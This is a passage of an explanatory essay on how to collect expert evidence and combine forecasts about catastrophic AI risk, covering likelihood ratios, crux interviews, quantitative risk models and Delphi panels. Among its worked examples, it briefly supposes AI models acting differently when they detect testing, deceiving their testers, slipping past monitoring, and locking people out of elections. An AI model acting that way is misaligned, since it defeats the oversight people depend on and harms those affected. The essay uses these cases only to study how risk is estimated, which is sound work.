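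Experts and superforecasters sometimes agree about consequences when they start from the same capability. In a pilot study, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), both groups estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration in the growth of *effective compute*, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. When they assumed that AI systems had outperformed human researchers in evaluations on month-long, open-ended projects, the median expert gave a 20.5% chance of the acceleration and the median superforecaster 18%. Both groups thought that AI beating humans at day-long tasks would give them little new information, because many already expected it by 2027. Both groups could be wrong about the acceleration, and faster AI research is several steps short of a catastrophe.

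Later steps in a risk estimate require other kinds of knowledge. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They also estimated how the risk would change if language models passed certain tests or if governments and companies adopted safeguards. The experts thought some of those test results would raise the risk substantially. Knowing how quickly models improve helps to predict when they will pass a test, but estimating how passing it would change the risk requires knowing what stops people from making biological weapons today.

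Organisers can score judges on some of these later steps without waiting for a disaster. About half of the survey Epoch AI examined concerned real-world effects, including AI-enabled cyberattacks and people losing control of AI systems. The XPT's next questions resolve in 2030 and include the use of nuclear weapons, the number of deadly public health emergencies, and whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave the last of these a 1% chance and AI experts 9%, although only five AI experts answered. The institute plans to use the results to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years differ in their views about extinction from those who don't.

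## Collecting evidence from experts in a form others can use

A judge can only use what the experts provide, which depends on what the organisers ask for. An open-ended request for views tends to produce conclusions, such as the philosopher's risk figures that some XPT experts cited. Organisers can ask for something more specific instead.

| What experts supply | What the judge still has to do | Main weakness |
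|---|---|---|
| Written evidence and arguments | Decide how much each item matters and combine them | Vivid writing can persuade more than it should |
| Likelihood ratios, which measure how strongly a finding favours one hypothesis over another | Choose a starting probability and watch for overlapping findings | The ratios contain the expert's own probability judgments |
| Cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a risk estimate substantially | Estimate how likely each answer is and how far it should move the risk | Experts and judges may have different cruxes |
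| Parts of a risk model, meaning the steps of a scenario, often with a probability for each | Check the structure and allow for what it leaves out | Models miss some routes to harm and some links between steps |

### Written evidence

Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* describes how the CIA's Office of Political Research collected written evidence in the 1970s, when it was estimating the chance of war in the Middle East and elsewhere. In each round, analysts sent a coordinator every relevant item they had seen, each described in one or two sentences with a date and a source. One item reported that Egypt's war minister had visited naval forces in Alexandria and asked them to stay vigilant. The coordinator merged the items and sent everyone the full list without the contributors' names. The analysts' submissions overlapped surprisingly little, so each analyst saw evidence they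 would otherwise have missed.

Short factual items work well for an outside judge, who can check them and doesn't have to guess what an expert meant by "likely". But a judge who isn't a specialist may not see why an item matters. An AI researcher who reports that a model behaved differently when it detected that it was being tested could add one sentence on which step towards catastrophe this affects, and another giving the most plausible harmless explanation.

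Longer arguments can explain more, but they can also mislead. According to *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a chapter on intelligence analysis, building a detailed scenario makes an event easier to imagine and therefore seem more probable. CIA analysts who did this for unlikely events usually took them a little more seriously afterward. Yet every added detail makes a scenario less probable, because one more thing has to be true. A gripping account of an AI takeover could therefore raise a judge's estimate without containing any evidence, and a detailed account of successful regulation could lower it in the same way.

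### Likelihood ratios

A *likelihood ratio* is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Suppose an expert thinks a test result is five times as probable in a world heading for an AI catastrophe as in a world that isn't. A judge who had put the risk at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and who accepts the expert's ratio should multiply the odds by five:

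new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio = (1 ÷ 99) × 5 = 5 ÷ 99

Odds of 5 to 99 equal a probability of 5/104, or about 4.8%. The expert has told the judge how much the evidence matters without saying how probable a catastrophe is.

Edwards, Phillips and colleagues (1968), in *Probabilistic information processing systems*, proposed a division of labour of this kind, with people estimating likelihood ratios and a computer combining them. Experiments at the University of Michigan suggested why a computer might help. Zlotnick, in *A Theorem for Prediction*, reports that volunteers read a series of events that might precede a war and gave likelihood ratios for each. When their own ratios implied odds of 19 to 1 in favour of war, they typically put the odds at only 2 to 1.

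This shows that the volunteers were inconsistent, but not which of their answers was better. They may have exaggerated the individual ratios, or sensed that some events repeated the same information. But volunteers were also too cautious in a simpler experiment with poker chips, where each draw was independent and anyone could calculate the correct ratio. People seem to lose information when they combine many small pieces of evidence in their heads, as Einhorn's pathologists did.

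A weakness of this calculation is that it can count the same evidence twice. Suppose the judge at 4.8% reads a second expert's memo about the same test result and multiplies by five again. The odds become 25 to 99, or about 20%, although the judge has learned nothing new. The correct multiplier for the second memo is how much more probable that memo is under one hypothesis than the other, given the first memo. If it only repeats the first, the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 4.8%. If it adds a detail worth a ratio of 1.5, the estimate rises to 7%.

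Zlotnick's rule was to merge items so closely related that rating them separately would be double counting. Several reports of one event became a single item, as did repeated broadcasts on one propaganda theme. The rule would matter a great deal for AI, where a company's technical report, three newspaper stories and a dozen experts may all describe the same experiment.

Merging leaves fewer items, so the starting odds have more influence. In 1967 the CIA tested the method on the evidence available before the Cuban missile crisis. Analysts started with odds of 10 to 1 against the Soviet Union shipping strategic missiles to Cuba. The evidence up to mid-September 1962 reduced the odds to 3 to 1 against, and by early October they were even. The analysts already knew the missiles had been there, which may have influenced their ratios. With the same ratios, an analyst who started at 100 to 1 against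 would still have been at 10 to 1 against in early October.

The XPT groups would have the same problem. If superforecasters at 0.38% and AI experts at 3% both accepted a likelihood ratio of five, their estimates would rise to 1.9% and 13%, still about a factor of seven apart. Zlotnick suggested that when evidence is scarce, an analyst might do best to report how far that evidence has shifted the odds. A divided procedure could also report this shift, and readers could apply it to their own starting estimates.

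Schweitzer's team used a similar method on live questions, but the same analysts submitted the evidence, rated it and chose their own starting probabilities. The calculations moved towards "no hostilities" earlier than the analysts' intuitive judgments did, and no hostilities occurred. This is encouraging, but a method that dismissed every threat too quickly would have done equally well. Schweitzer accepted that nobody could know the method's predictive value until a war broke out during a study.

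He also noticed that evidence lists favour events over non-events. If a country preparing for war would normally call up its reserves, its failure to do so is evidence of peace, but no analyst will have a report to submit. The team partly solved this by adding an item for the probability, under each hypothesis, that *only* the listed events would have occurred. An AI dossier could similarly include an item for the probability that nobody would yet have seen a particular kind of incident if the danger were real.

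### Why a likelihood ratio is also a probability judgment

Forensic scientists have argued for years about whether one person can supply a likelihood ratio for another to use. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) describes the standard division of work, in which a juror or other decision-maker starts with prior odds of guilt and an expert supplies the likelihood ratio for evidence such as a fingerprint. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes and the UK's Royal Statistical Society both recommend likelihood ratios.

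The statisticians Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, object that the theory behind the calculation doesn't support this handover. It tells people how to update their beliefs using their *own* likelihood ratios, and gives them no reason to adopt someone else's. The two people's ratios can differ even when they agree about the evidence, because a hypothesis such as "guilty" usually covers several scenarios. The ratio then depends on how probable each scenario is:

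likelihood ratio = (w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + …) ÷ (v₁M₁ + v₂M₂ + …)

Each L is the probability of the evidence in one scenario where the hypothesis is true, and each w is that scenario's share of the hypothesis's total probability. The Ms and vs are defined the same way for scenarios where the hypothesis is false.

Suppose an expert and a judge agree that an AI model had a 60% chance of deceiving its testers if loss of control will cause a catastrophe, a 10% chance if deliberate misuse will cause one, and a 10% chance if there will be no catastrophe. The expert thinks 80% of the risk comes from loss of control, so the chance of this finding if there will be a catastrophe is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%. Dividing by the 10% chance if there will be no catastrophe gives a likelihood ratio of 5. The judge thinks only 20% of the risk comes from loss of control, which gives 20% and a ratio of 2. If the probability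 of catastrophe starts at 1%, the expert's ratio raises it to 4.8% and the judge's raises it to 2%. A judge who accepts the expert's ratio therefore unknowingly accepts the expert's view of how a catastrophe would happen.

Organisers can reduce this problem by asking the expert for the three separate percentages and leaving the 80/20 split to the judge. The percentages are still probability judgments, so evidence gathering is never completely separate from them. Lund and Iyer recommend calculating the ratio under several sets of reasonable assumptions and showing the range. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2016), an earlier paper with the same main title, distinguishes experts' personal interpretations from information they can transfer, and argues that experts should help decision-makers form their own interpretations.

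A judge can also treat the expert's ratio as data, as Heinrich suggested doing with experts' estimates. *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations* (2024) applies the same idea to forensic likelihood ratios. Suppose a worried AI researcher would report a ratio of five in 80% of cases where a catastrophe was coming and in 60% of cases where it wasn't. The judge would then replace the five with 80/60, or about 1.3, which raises a 1% estimate only to 1.3%. Forensic experts can be tested on samples of known origin to estimate these percentages, but AI researchers predicting catastrophe can't be tested this way.

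### Interviews about what would change an expert's mind

Organisers can also ask experts for cruxes, so that the judges know what to watch for, and leave the probabilities to the judges. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's attempt to collect cruxes about human extinction from AI from three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk.

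Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewer first asked the participant to estimate the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100. The participant then thought of events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by a date such as 2030 and would raise that estimate the most. They chose the best one, added detail to it, and gave a new estimate that assumed it had happened. They repeated this for later dates to build a *conditional tree*, a diagram of how one event changes the probability of the next.

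The institute's staff turned the results into 75 questions precise enough to settle. One expert had described a "warning shot" in which AI locks many people out of some important part of life. In the final version, this would count as having happened if, for example, AI systems in some country kept at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election by 2030. McCaslin and colleagues thought that drafting such questions would have been an inefficient use of the experts' time and was not what experts do best.

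To find the most useful questions, the researchers measured their *value of information*, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their estimate. This depends on how far each answer would move the estimate and how likely that answer is:

value of information = c × D(yes) + (1 − c) × D(no)

Here c is the chance that the answer is yes. D measures the distance between the old probability of extinction, p, and the new one, q, after that answer:

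D = q ln(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

The researchers then divided the result by the highest possible score for any question, which is the value of learning for certain whether extinction will happen.

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 1% and thinks there is a 10% chance of an event that would raise that estimate to 5%. For these numbers to be consistent, the estimate must fall to about 0.56% if the event doesn't happen. The question of whether the event will happen then scores about 9% of the maximum. A question about an event that would raise the estimate to 50%, but has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, scores about 3%, because the forecaster will probably learn very little by waiting to see whether it happens.

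Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions, and the researchers used these quick answers and other ratings to choose a shorter list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each question on that list. Seven of them later rated popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Among questions that resolve after 2030, they were on average eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

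Because the panel was small, individual answers had a large effect on the averages. The question about AI locking people out scored 3.55% of the maximum on average, the second-highest result. One superforecaster gave the event only a 0.5% chance but would have raised their risk estimate from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That answer scored about 25% of the maximum, and without that person the average would have been about 0.5%. McCaslin and colleagues point out that an outlier in a small group may represent a real body of opinion, but they also caution against reading much into the rankings.

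The comparison also used a fairly weak baseline. People on forecasting sites choose questions they find interesting or important, and nobody had selected the popular questions for how informative they were about extinction. A harder test would compare the experts' cruxes with cruxes that superforecasters had written after an equally careful interview. That would show whether the benefit came from the experts' knowledge or from the interview method.

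Experts and superforecasters also disagreed about which questions mattered. For a separate group of 11 experts, one of the best questions was whether, by 2070, anyone would have built a very capable AI system that showed good evidence of being safe. It scored 15% of the maximum with these experts and 0.4% with the superforecasters, who were more interested in specific harms. If organisers collect only the cruxes that experts find persuasive, the judges may learn what worries the experts but miss the evidence that would change their own minds.

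The answers about how far an event would raise the risk are also hard to transfer between people, because they depend on how likely each person thought the event was. Someone who gives an event a 50% chance can at most double their risk estimate when it happens, because the original estimate already accounts for that chance. For example, they can't put the total risk at 1% and the risk after the event at 5%, since a 50% chance of a 5% risk already contributes 2.5%. Many of the superforecasters initially broke this limit. Someone who thought the same event much less likely could multiply their estimate by ten.

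Nobody yet knows whether the forecasters would change their minds as they predicted. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking them again once the 2030 questions have resolved. Two of the seven superforecasters who considered combinations of events had already raised their risk estimates about fourfold since the main survey, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. They may have been responding to months of AI news, or imagining the scenarios in detail may have made extinction seem more likely.

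A practical reason for dividing the work is that the experts in the study were willing to be interviewed but much less keen to spend time rating questions afterwards. Many said the interview format led them to think in new ways.

### Building a risk model from parts

A crux can show a judge what to watch, but it doesn't show how a chain of events adds up to a catastrophe. The organisation SaferAI has developed a way to calculate this, described by Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. It goes roughly like this:

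1. Choose a few scenarios that represent a larger area of risk.
2. Divide each scenario into parts. For misuse, these are how many people try, how often they try, the chance that they complete each step, and the harm if they succeed.
3. Estimate each part as it would be without AI, using past cases where they exist.
4. Choose measurable signs of what AI can do, usually scores on benchmark tests.
5. Ask experts what each part would be if an AI system could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. They give a best guess, a low and high value, and their confidence that the truth lies between them.
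6. Have a computer draw values from the experts' ranges many times, run them through the model, and report the spread of results.

Experts estimate the parts in two rounds, with a discussion in between, using the IDEA protocol. They still judge probabilities, but only for narrow questions close to what they know, and a computer combines their estimates. Organisers could divide the work further by having experts design the steps and generalist forecasters estimate those that depend on politics or human behaviour.

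When every step has to happen, the calculation is a multiplication. Suppose a scenario requires four failures in the same year:

| Step | Chance, given the steps before it |
|---|---|
| A developer trains a system with a dangerous flaw | 50% |
| Testing misses the flaw | 20% |
| Monitoring misses it after release | 10% |
| Nobody stops the system before it does great harm | 10% |

The chance of the whole sequence is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. Small errors in the estimates also multiply. If the true probability of each step is 1.5 times the estimate, the chance of the whole sequence is about 0.5%, five times as high.

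Dependence between steps can cause a larger error. If monitoring misses 60% of the flaws that got past the testers, rather than 10%, the total becomes 0.6%. SaferAI tries to prevent this by asking experts how likely each step is if the earlier steps have happened, but experts have to remember to answer that question rather than the simpler one of how likely the step is on its own.

SaferAI's calculation still leaves out some links between parts. For instance, more people might attempt an attack if AI made success more likely. Suppose two futures are equally likely, one with 10 attempts that each have a 1% chance of success and one with 100 attempts that each have a 10% chance. The expected number of successes is 0.1 in the first and 10 in the second, an average of about 5. Multiplying the average number of attempts by the average chance of success gives only about 3.

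A model can also leave out whole routes to the same harm. If there are two independent routes, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)

If a second route has a probability of 1%, adding it to the 0.1% route above gives a total of about 1.1%. An analyst who had thought only of the first route would underestimate the total by a factor of eleven, however carefully the experts had estimated its steps. Modellers can add a "leak" term, an allowance for routes they haven't thought of. Murray and colleagues acknowledge its importance but set it to zero for simplicity. For AI catastrophe, where much of the danger may lie in unfamiliar scenarios, it could be the most important number in the model. It would also have to come almost entirely from judgment, so it is a good question for skilled forecasters.

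Dividing a scenario into smaller steps makes each step easier to estimate and to match to a benchmark. But an expert who estimates a broad step, such as whether an attacker will get into a system at all, can account for methods that a list of narrower steps would omit. With narrower steps, experts may also imagine different methods, so their combined answers may not describe any scenario that could happen. SaferAI therefore stops dividing a step when choosing the sub-steps would introduce more error than letting experts judge the step as a whole.

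Long chains are also a problem for arguments that an AI system is safe. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines part of a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Reaching 95% confidence in the conclusion of an argument with just seven independent components required 99.3% confidence in each one. Barrett, Fox and colleagues, who wrote the paper, doubt that anyone could be that sure of components that require predictions, though an argument with several independent lines of support might need less confidence in each.

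SaferAI applied its method to the risk that criminals and governments will use AI in cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine scenarios. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change one scenario, and AI-simulated experts provided estimates for the other eight. The human experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage they would do, and less about the chance of completing each step. They also disagreed more when considering more capable AI systems.

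Probabilities can't go above 100%, which partly explains why the experts' answers were closer together on those questions. But organisers can still use the result to see where better evidence would help most. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. They hope publishing the numbers will let experts see exactly where they disagree, which a description such as "significant risk" would hide.

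The researchers also tested whether an expert reviewer was paying attention. They gave one cybersecurity specialist twelve probabilities to check, after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for those three. The specialist objected to all three. A test with one reviewer is very small, but organisers of a procedure that separates evidence gathering from probability judgment could easily run the same check.

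A single such model could take each expert up to a month of part-time work. The benchmarks also go out of date, since a test can no longer be used to distinguish between AI systems once most of them get nearly everything right.

### Choosing what the judges see

Whoever decides which evidence reaches the judges can influence the result without estimating anything. The CIA's coordinator was deliberately given little discretion, and included even marginal items because the analysts could ignore them. That works for short lists, but a dossier on AI risk would need a stricter editor, who should not be an advocate for either side. The editor could publish a list of what they left out and let contributors check how the dossier presents their evidence.

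Finding contributors with different views may be harder than editing their contributions. McCaslin and colleagues wanted some interviewees who expected high risk and some who expected low risk, but recruited them through their funders and professional networks. Thirteen of the 21 experts put the chance of extinction above 10%, and only one put it below 1%. The researchers brought in the three superforecasters partly to represent the sceptics. In a dossier, well-informed AI researchers who think the risk is low would do this better, because the judges need the strongest evidence on each side.

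Giving each case the same number of pages prevents one side from winning by presenting more material, which is a danger if judges add up many small items. Ten items with a likelihood ratio of only 1.2 each have a combined ratio of about six if a judge treats them as independent. But equal space may suggest that the two cases are equally strong. One solution is to organise the dossier by question, with the best evidence for each answer and a reply from the other side. The editor can then say when one side has little to offer on a question.

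Contributors may also have something to gain from the result. An AI company benefits commercially if people think its products are safe, while a group that campaigns about AI risk may raise more money if people are alarmed. Excluding everyone with an interest would exclude much of the relevant knowledge. Organisers can instead ask contributors to declare their employers, funding and investments, and ask someone else to look for flaws. Barrett and colleagues recommend that outside challengers do this for AI developers' safety cases.

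Judges can also allow for a contributor's motives. Zlotnick advised analysts to treat unverified reports much as they treated propaganda, by asking how much more likely someone would be to make the claim if the hypothesis were true. Suppose a company announces that its model has passed a safety test. If the company can repeat the test and publish only a success, it might make the announcement 90% of the time with a safe model and 60% of the time with an unsafe one, so the announcement is only 1.5 times as likely if the model is safe. If the company had to publish its first result, and safe models passed 90% of the time but unsafe ones only 20%, the ratio would be 4.5. Judges therefore need to know the publication rule as well as the result.

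Zlotnick also warned against letting a belief about the hypothesis determine how reliable a source seems. A judge who distrusts every alarming report because they think catastrophe is unlikely, and then concludes from the remaining reports that it is unlikely, is reasoning in a circle. Organisers could have someone rate the reliability of sources before anyone estimates the risk.

Some of the most relevant evidence is confidential, including tests of unreleased models and records of incidents inside companies. Touzet and colleagues note that outside researchers cannot even access the internal parameters of many models, and that nobody has settled who should model AI risks, who should audit the models, or how to share the results. In one possible arrangement they describe, developers model the risks and independent experts audit the work.

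In a divided procedure, the organisers could give a few judges access to confidential evidence under a legal agreement and have the others work from the public dossier. If the two groups were similar to begin with, publishing both groups' estimates would show how much the confidential evidence changed the estimates without revealing it. However, the comparison will be misleading if a company allows access only to reassuring material. The organisers should therefore choose which records to request and report any refusals.

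The last decision is whether to show the judges the experts' own probability estimates. A judge who sees that most contributors put the risk at 20% may move towards that figure before weighing the evidence, which would turn the procedure into an indirect survey of experts. But the experts' estimates may reflect knowledge they couldn't put into words, and this would be lost if organisers withheld them. Organisers can instead ask the judges for an estimate based on the evidence alone, then show them the experts' estimates and ask again. If they record both answers, they can see how much the judges changed their minds and, on questions that resolve soon, check whether the second answer was more accurate.

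Experts can still state their own probability estimates, even if the judges don't see them. In the CIA's early studies, the charts showed each analyst's name next to their calculated probabilities, and a few analysts adjusted their ratings of the evidence to get the result they wanted. Schweitzer's team removed the names and gave the analysts a separate, signed chart for their hunches, which almost eliminated the problem. AI experts who can publish a personal estimate elsewhere may similarly feel less need to slant their evidence to support it.

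## Exchanging reasons before the final estimate: Delphi and its variants

A dossier carries evidence from experts to judges, but members of a *Delphi* panel fill both roles. They answer a question anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers or reasons, and answer again. Experiments on the method are therefore useful evidence on whether and how people change an estimate after reading someone else's reasons for a different one.

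Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, wanted the most reliable consensus they could get from a group of experts. They worked at the RAND Corporation, which advised the US Air Force. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, they asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-sized bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and after several more questionnaires they ranged from 167 to 360. Nobody knew the right answer, so the narrower range showed that the experts agreed more closely, but not that their estimates had become more accurate.

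Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, describes a version with four questionnaires (Helmer used both surnames). It goes roughly like this:

1. Each expert answers the question privately.
2. The organiser sends everyone the median and the range that contains the middle half of the answers. The experts answer again.
3. Anyone outside that range defends their answer or changes it. The organiser edits the reasons and circulates them without names.
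4. The experts can reply with counterarguments before they give a final answer. The organiser usually reports the median.

Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, explains what each feature should prevent:

| Feature | Problem in ordinary meetings |
|---|---|
| Anonymous answers | The person who talks most sways the group, and talking a lot has little to do with knowing a lot |
| Controlled feedback between rounds | Much of the talk serves personal or group interests and doesn't help to answer the question |
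| A statistical summary as the group's answer | People feel pressure to conform, because the group has to agree on something |

The procedure is slow. A three-round study usually takes three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), which tried the procedure with language models in place of the experts.

### How often Delphi beats meetings and averages

*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviews the experiments on Delphi. Delphi panels were more accurate than the plain average of estimates from people working alone in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and about equal in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one, and about equal in two. The review found no consistent advantage over other structured methods, such as having people write down their ideas privately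 before discussing them.

These counts favour Delphi but don't show how large its advantage was, and many of the experiments were weak. Rowe and Wright warn that a typical laboratory Delphi differs from the original design, and that experimenters often failed to control the panel's expertise or the feedback it got. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, published with the review, adds that the few validation studies often left out the conditions needed to tell which part of the method had worked.

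Sample size is another problem, because each panel supplies only one group answer to each question. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, calculate that a proper comparison of five-person and nine-person panels would take 60 panels of each size, or 840 people. Of the two earlier experiments they found on panel size, one had at most seven observations per condition and the other tested a single panel of each size.

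A larger experiment found no significant difference in overall accuracy between methods. *Comparing face to face meetings nominal groups Delphi and prediction markets* (2010) reports on 227 people who answered ten factual questions in 44 groups, 11 for each method. Delphi did better than face-to-face meetings on two questions and equally well on the other eight. However, the task didn't depend on anyone knowing something the others didn't, so the groups had little to gain from exchanging information. A divided procedure is meant for situations where the experts know a great deal that the judges don't.

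Dalkey describes a forecasting study by Campbell that was much more favourable to Delphi. Graduate students predicted 16 economic indices, using either Delphi or any method they liked. The Delphi forecasts were better on 13 indices and worse on two. Campbell then had the teams meet to discuss four or five of the indices. Discussion made most of the Delphi teams' answers worse but improved most of the other teams' answers. Meetings may therefore help people who haven't already compared their answers in a more orderly way.

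### Feedback of numbers, reasons and facts

For a divided procedure, which part of the feedback makes Delphi work matters more than whether Delphi works. If panels improve only because outliers see the median and move towards it, the research gives little support for passing on reasons.

In 1968 Dalkey's team at RAND ran a long series of experiments, mostly with students from the University of California, Los Angeles. A typical question was how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. The students didn't know the answers but knew enough to make a sensible guess. Between rounds they normally saw only the median and the range of the middle half of the answers. Over 220 questions, this feedback made the panel's median more accurate on 89 and less accurate on 51, and left it unchanged on 80.

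Dalkey's explanation depends on the people who don't change their answers, who were closer to the truth on average to begin with. Suppose the right answer is 100. Two members say 100 and 120 and won't change their answers, and two others say 180 and 240. The average is 160. If the second pair both move to 160, the average falls to 135, which is closer to the truth although nobody has learned anything about the subject. If the members who held firm had been the ones who were wrong, the same process would have made the average less accurate. People with strong public positions on AI risk may well be slow to change their estimates whether or not they are right.

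People can also change their answers without any feedback. Dalkey asked one panel to answer again a day later without showing them the others' answers, and its median improved on nine questions and got worse on nine. A comparison panel that received feedback improved on eight and got worse on five. But in Rowe and Wright's *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting* (1996), where people forecast economic and political events, accuracy rose even without feedback. Some of the apparent benefit of exchanging views may therefore come from answering twice.

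Dalkey then tested directly whether sharing reasons helped. In one panel, members with unusual second-round answers explained them, and everyone read a summary before answering a third time. The median improved on four of 20 questions and got worse on eight. In a panel that saw only numbers, it improved on four and got worse on one. Neither change was statistically significant, but there was no sign that the reasons helped. They did lead people to change their answers more, since 12 medians changed instead of five. The reasons may not have helped because only members far from the median had to give them, and those members tended to be less accurate.

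He pointed out that the students had only been exchanging opinions, and that hard information might have a different effect. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, added a relevant fact to the usual statistical feedback. Accuracy improved by a statistically significant amount, and people changed more of their answers. Giving each person their percentile in the group was no better than the usual feedback.

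The result with facts is encouraging for a procedure in which experts supply evidence. But it comes from 20 general-knowledge questions whose answers the experimenters knew, so they could choose a fact that pointed toward the correct answer. An AI expert has to choose relevant facts without knowing the outcome.

The results of the 1996 experiment were more favorable to exchanging reasons. According to *The Delphi technique as forecasting* (2014), a summary of Rowe and Wright's review, people who read reasons changed fewer answers than the other participants but gained the most in accuracy. We would want judges to respond this way, ignoring most arguments and changing their answers only for good ones.

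Bolger and colleagues did not find it in a larger experiment. They asked 30 people recruited online to answer ten yes-or-no forecasting questions and give reasons. One question was whether Vladimir Putin would send troops into another country. Another 252 people then answered the same questions. After each answer, they read between 6 and 18 answers with reasons, two-thirds of which disagreed with theirs, and could then change their own.

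Even in the conditions with the most changes, people changed only slightly more than one answer in ten. Those who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking changed their answers more often, while stated confidence made no difference. Changes for the better and for the worse roughly cancelled out, so accuracy did not improve.

Good reasons may still have had a small effect in these results. Most first answers were right. If 65 out of 100 were right and five people switched in each direction, then one in seven of those who were wrong changed their minds, compared with one in 13 of those who were right. Everyone faced the same two-to-one majority against them, so the size of the majority can't explain the difference. People with wrong answers may have found the opposing reasons more convincing, or may have had doubts that their confidence ratings didn't capture.

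The design also put Delphi at a disadvantage. In a normal panel, the majority view is some guide to the truth, but here people who were right always saw a majority that was wrong. The reasons came from members of the public, who had no special knowledge of the questions. With only ten events, luck matters. On one question, changes for the worse greatly outnumbered changes for the better.

People's willingness to change also depended on how much they had to read. It fell when the panel grew from 7 to 10 people (including the participant), then rose again in larger panels. Bolger and colleagues speculate that readers weigh the arguments when there are only a few, but when there are many, they give up and count how many people hold each view. If so, readers might treat a dossier of 18 expert statements more like an opinion poll than a set of arguments.

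### Agreement without accuracy

Delphi panels reliably move closer together, and it is tempting to take this as progress. Suppose five people estimate a quantity whose true value is 30. They see that the median is 20, and then answer again:

| | Answers | Range | Panel's mean | Error of the mean | Average member's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 10, 15, 20, 40, 60 | 50 | 29 | 1 | 17 |
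| After feedback | 15, 18, 20, 25, 32 | 17 | 22 | 8 | 8.8 |

The panel agrees much more, but its mean is much less accurate. Before the feedback, the two high answers balanced the low ones. The high answers were also furthest from the median, so they moved the most. The average member has become more accurate, which makes the exercise look even more successful than it was. The median hasn't moved, because nobody crossed it.

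Dalkey found that people's second answers moved toward the panel's median much more strongly than toward the true answer. In the first round, panels that disagreed more also tended to be further from the right answer, so a wide spread was a useful warning of error. After feedback, panels made larger errors for a given amount of disagreement. He concluded that they had converged too much. Organisers should therefore publish the first-round range beside the final one, because the final range alone gives readers too much reason for confidence.

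Anonymity doesn't remove all the pressure to agree. In *Improving the Delphi process*, Bolger and Wright review research in social psychology and argue that panel members may take another member's confidence as a mark of status even when it is a poor guide to expertise. They also argue that a visible consensus strongly influences members by itself.

Organisers of Delphi studies tend to measure agreement because they can do so at once. Meijering and Tobi (2016) ran a real Delphi study in which some experts received reasons and statistics and others received only reasons. They compared the two groups on dropout, opinion change and agreement. For a forecast about 2100, those are the only results anyone could report, and none would show whether the panel had become more accurate.

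### The IDEA protocol

The *IDEA protocol* ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), which Murray and colleagues use for their AI risk models, is a modified Delphi that allows more discussion. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues describe the steps in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (2020). Each member studies the question and gives a private estimate. The members then see each other's estimates and discuss them, by email or in person. Each gives a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these, usually with a plain average, without requiring the members to agree.

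For quantities, members usually answer four questions:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

The usual alternative is to fix the confidence level in advance, for example by asking for a range with a 90% chance of containing the truth. People tend to give ranges that are far too narrow, as the British experts did when forecasting the size of the COVID-19 pandemic. With the four questions, members choose a range first and then judge how much they trust it.

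Because members choose different levels of confidence, organisers have to put the ranges on a common scale before averaging them. Suppose an expert is estimating how many times AI agents will break into outside computer systems next year. The expert gives a lowest value of 4, a highest of 22, a best estimate of 10, and 60% confidence. To turn this into an 80% range, the organisers can multiply the distance on each side of the best estimate by 80/60:

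lower end = 10 − (10 − 4) × 80/60 = 2

upper end = 10 + (22 − 10) × 80/60 = 26

If a second expert's 80% range is 6 to 34, the average range is 4 to 30.

This simple stretching can fail for very small probabilities. Suppose an expert's best estimate of a risk is 1%, with a range of 0.1% to 10% and 50% confidence. Stretching the distances from the best estimate to reach 80% confidence puts the lower end below zero and the upper end at about 15%. Stretching the ratios to the best estimate instead gives a range of about 0.025% to 40%, which stays above zero and better reflects the judgment of someone who thinks in factors of ten.

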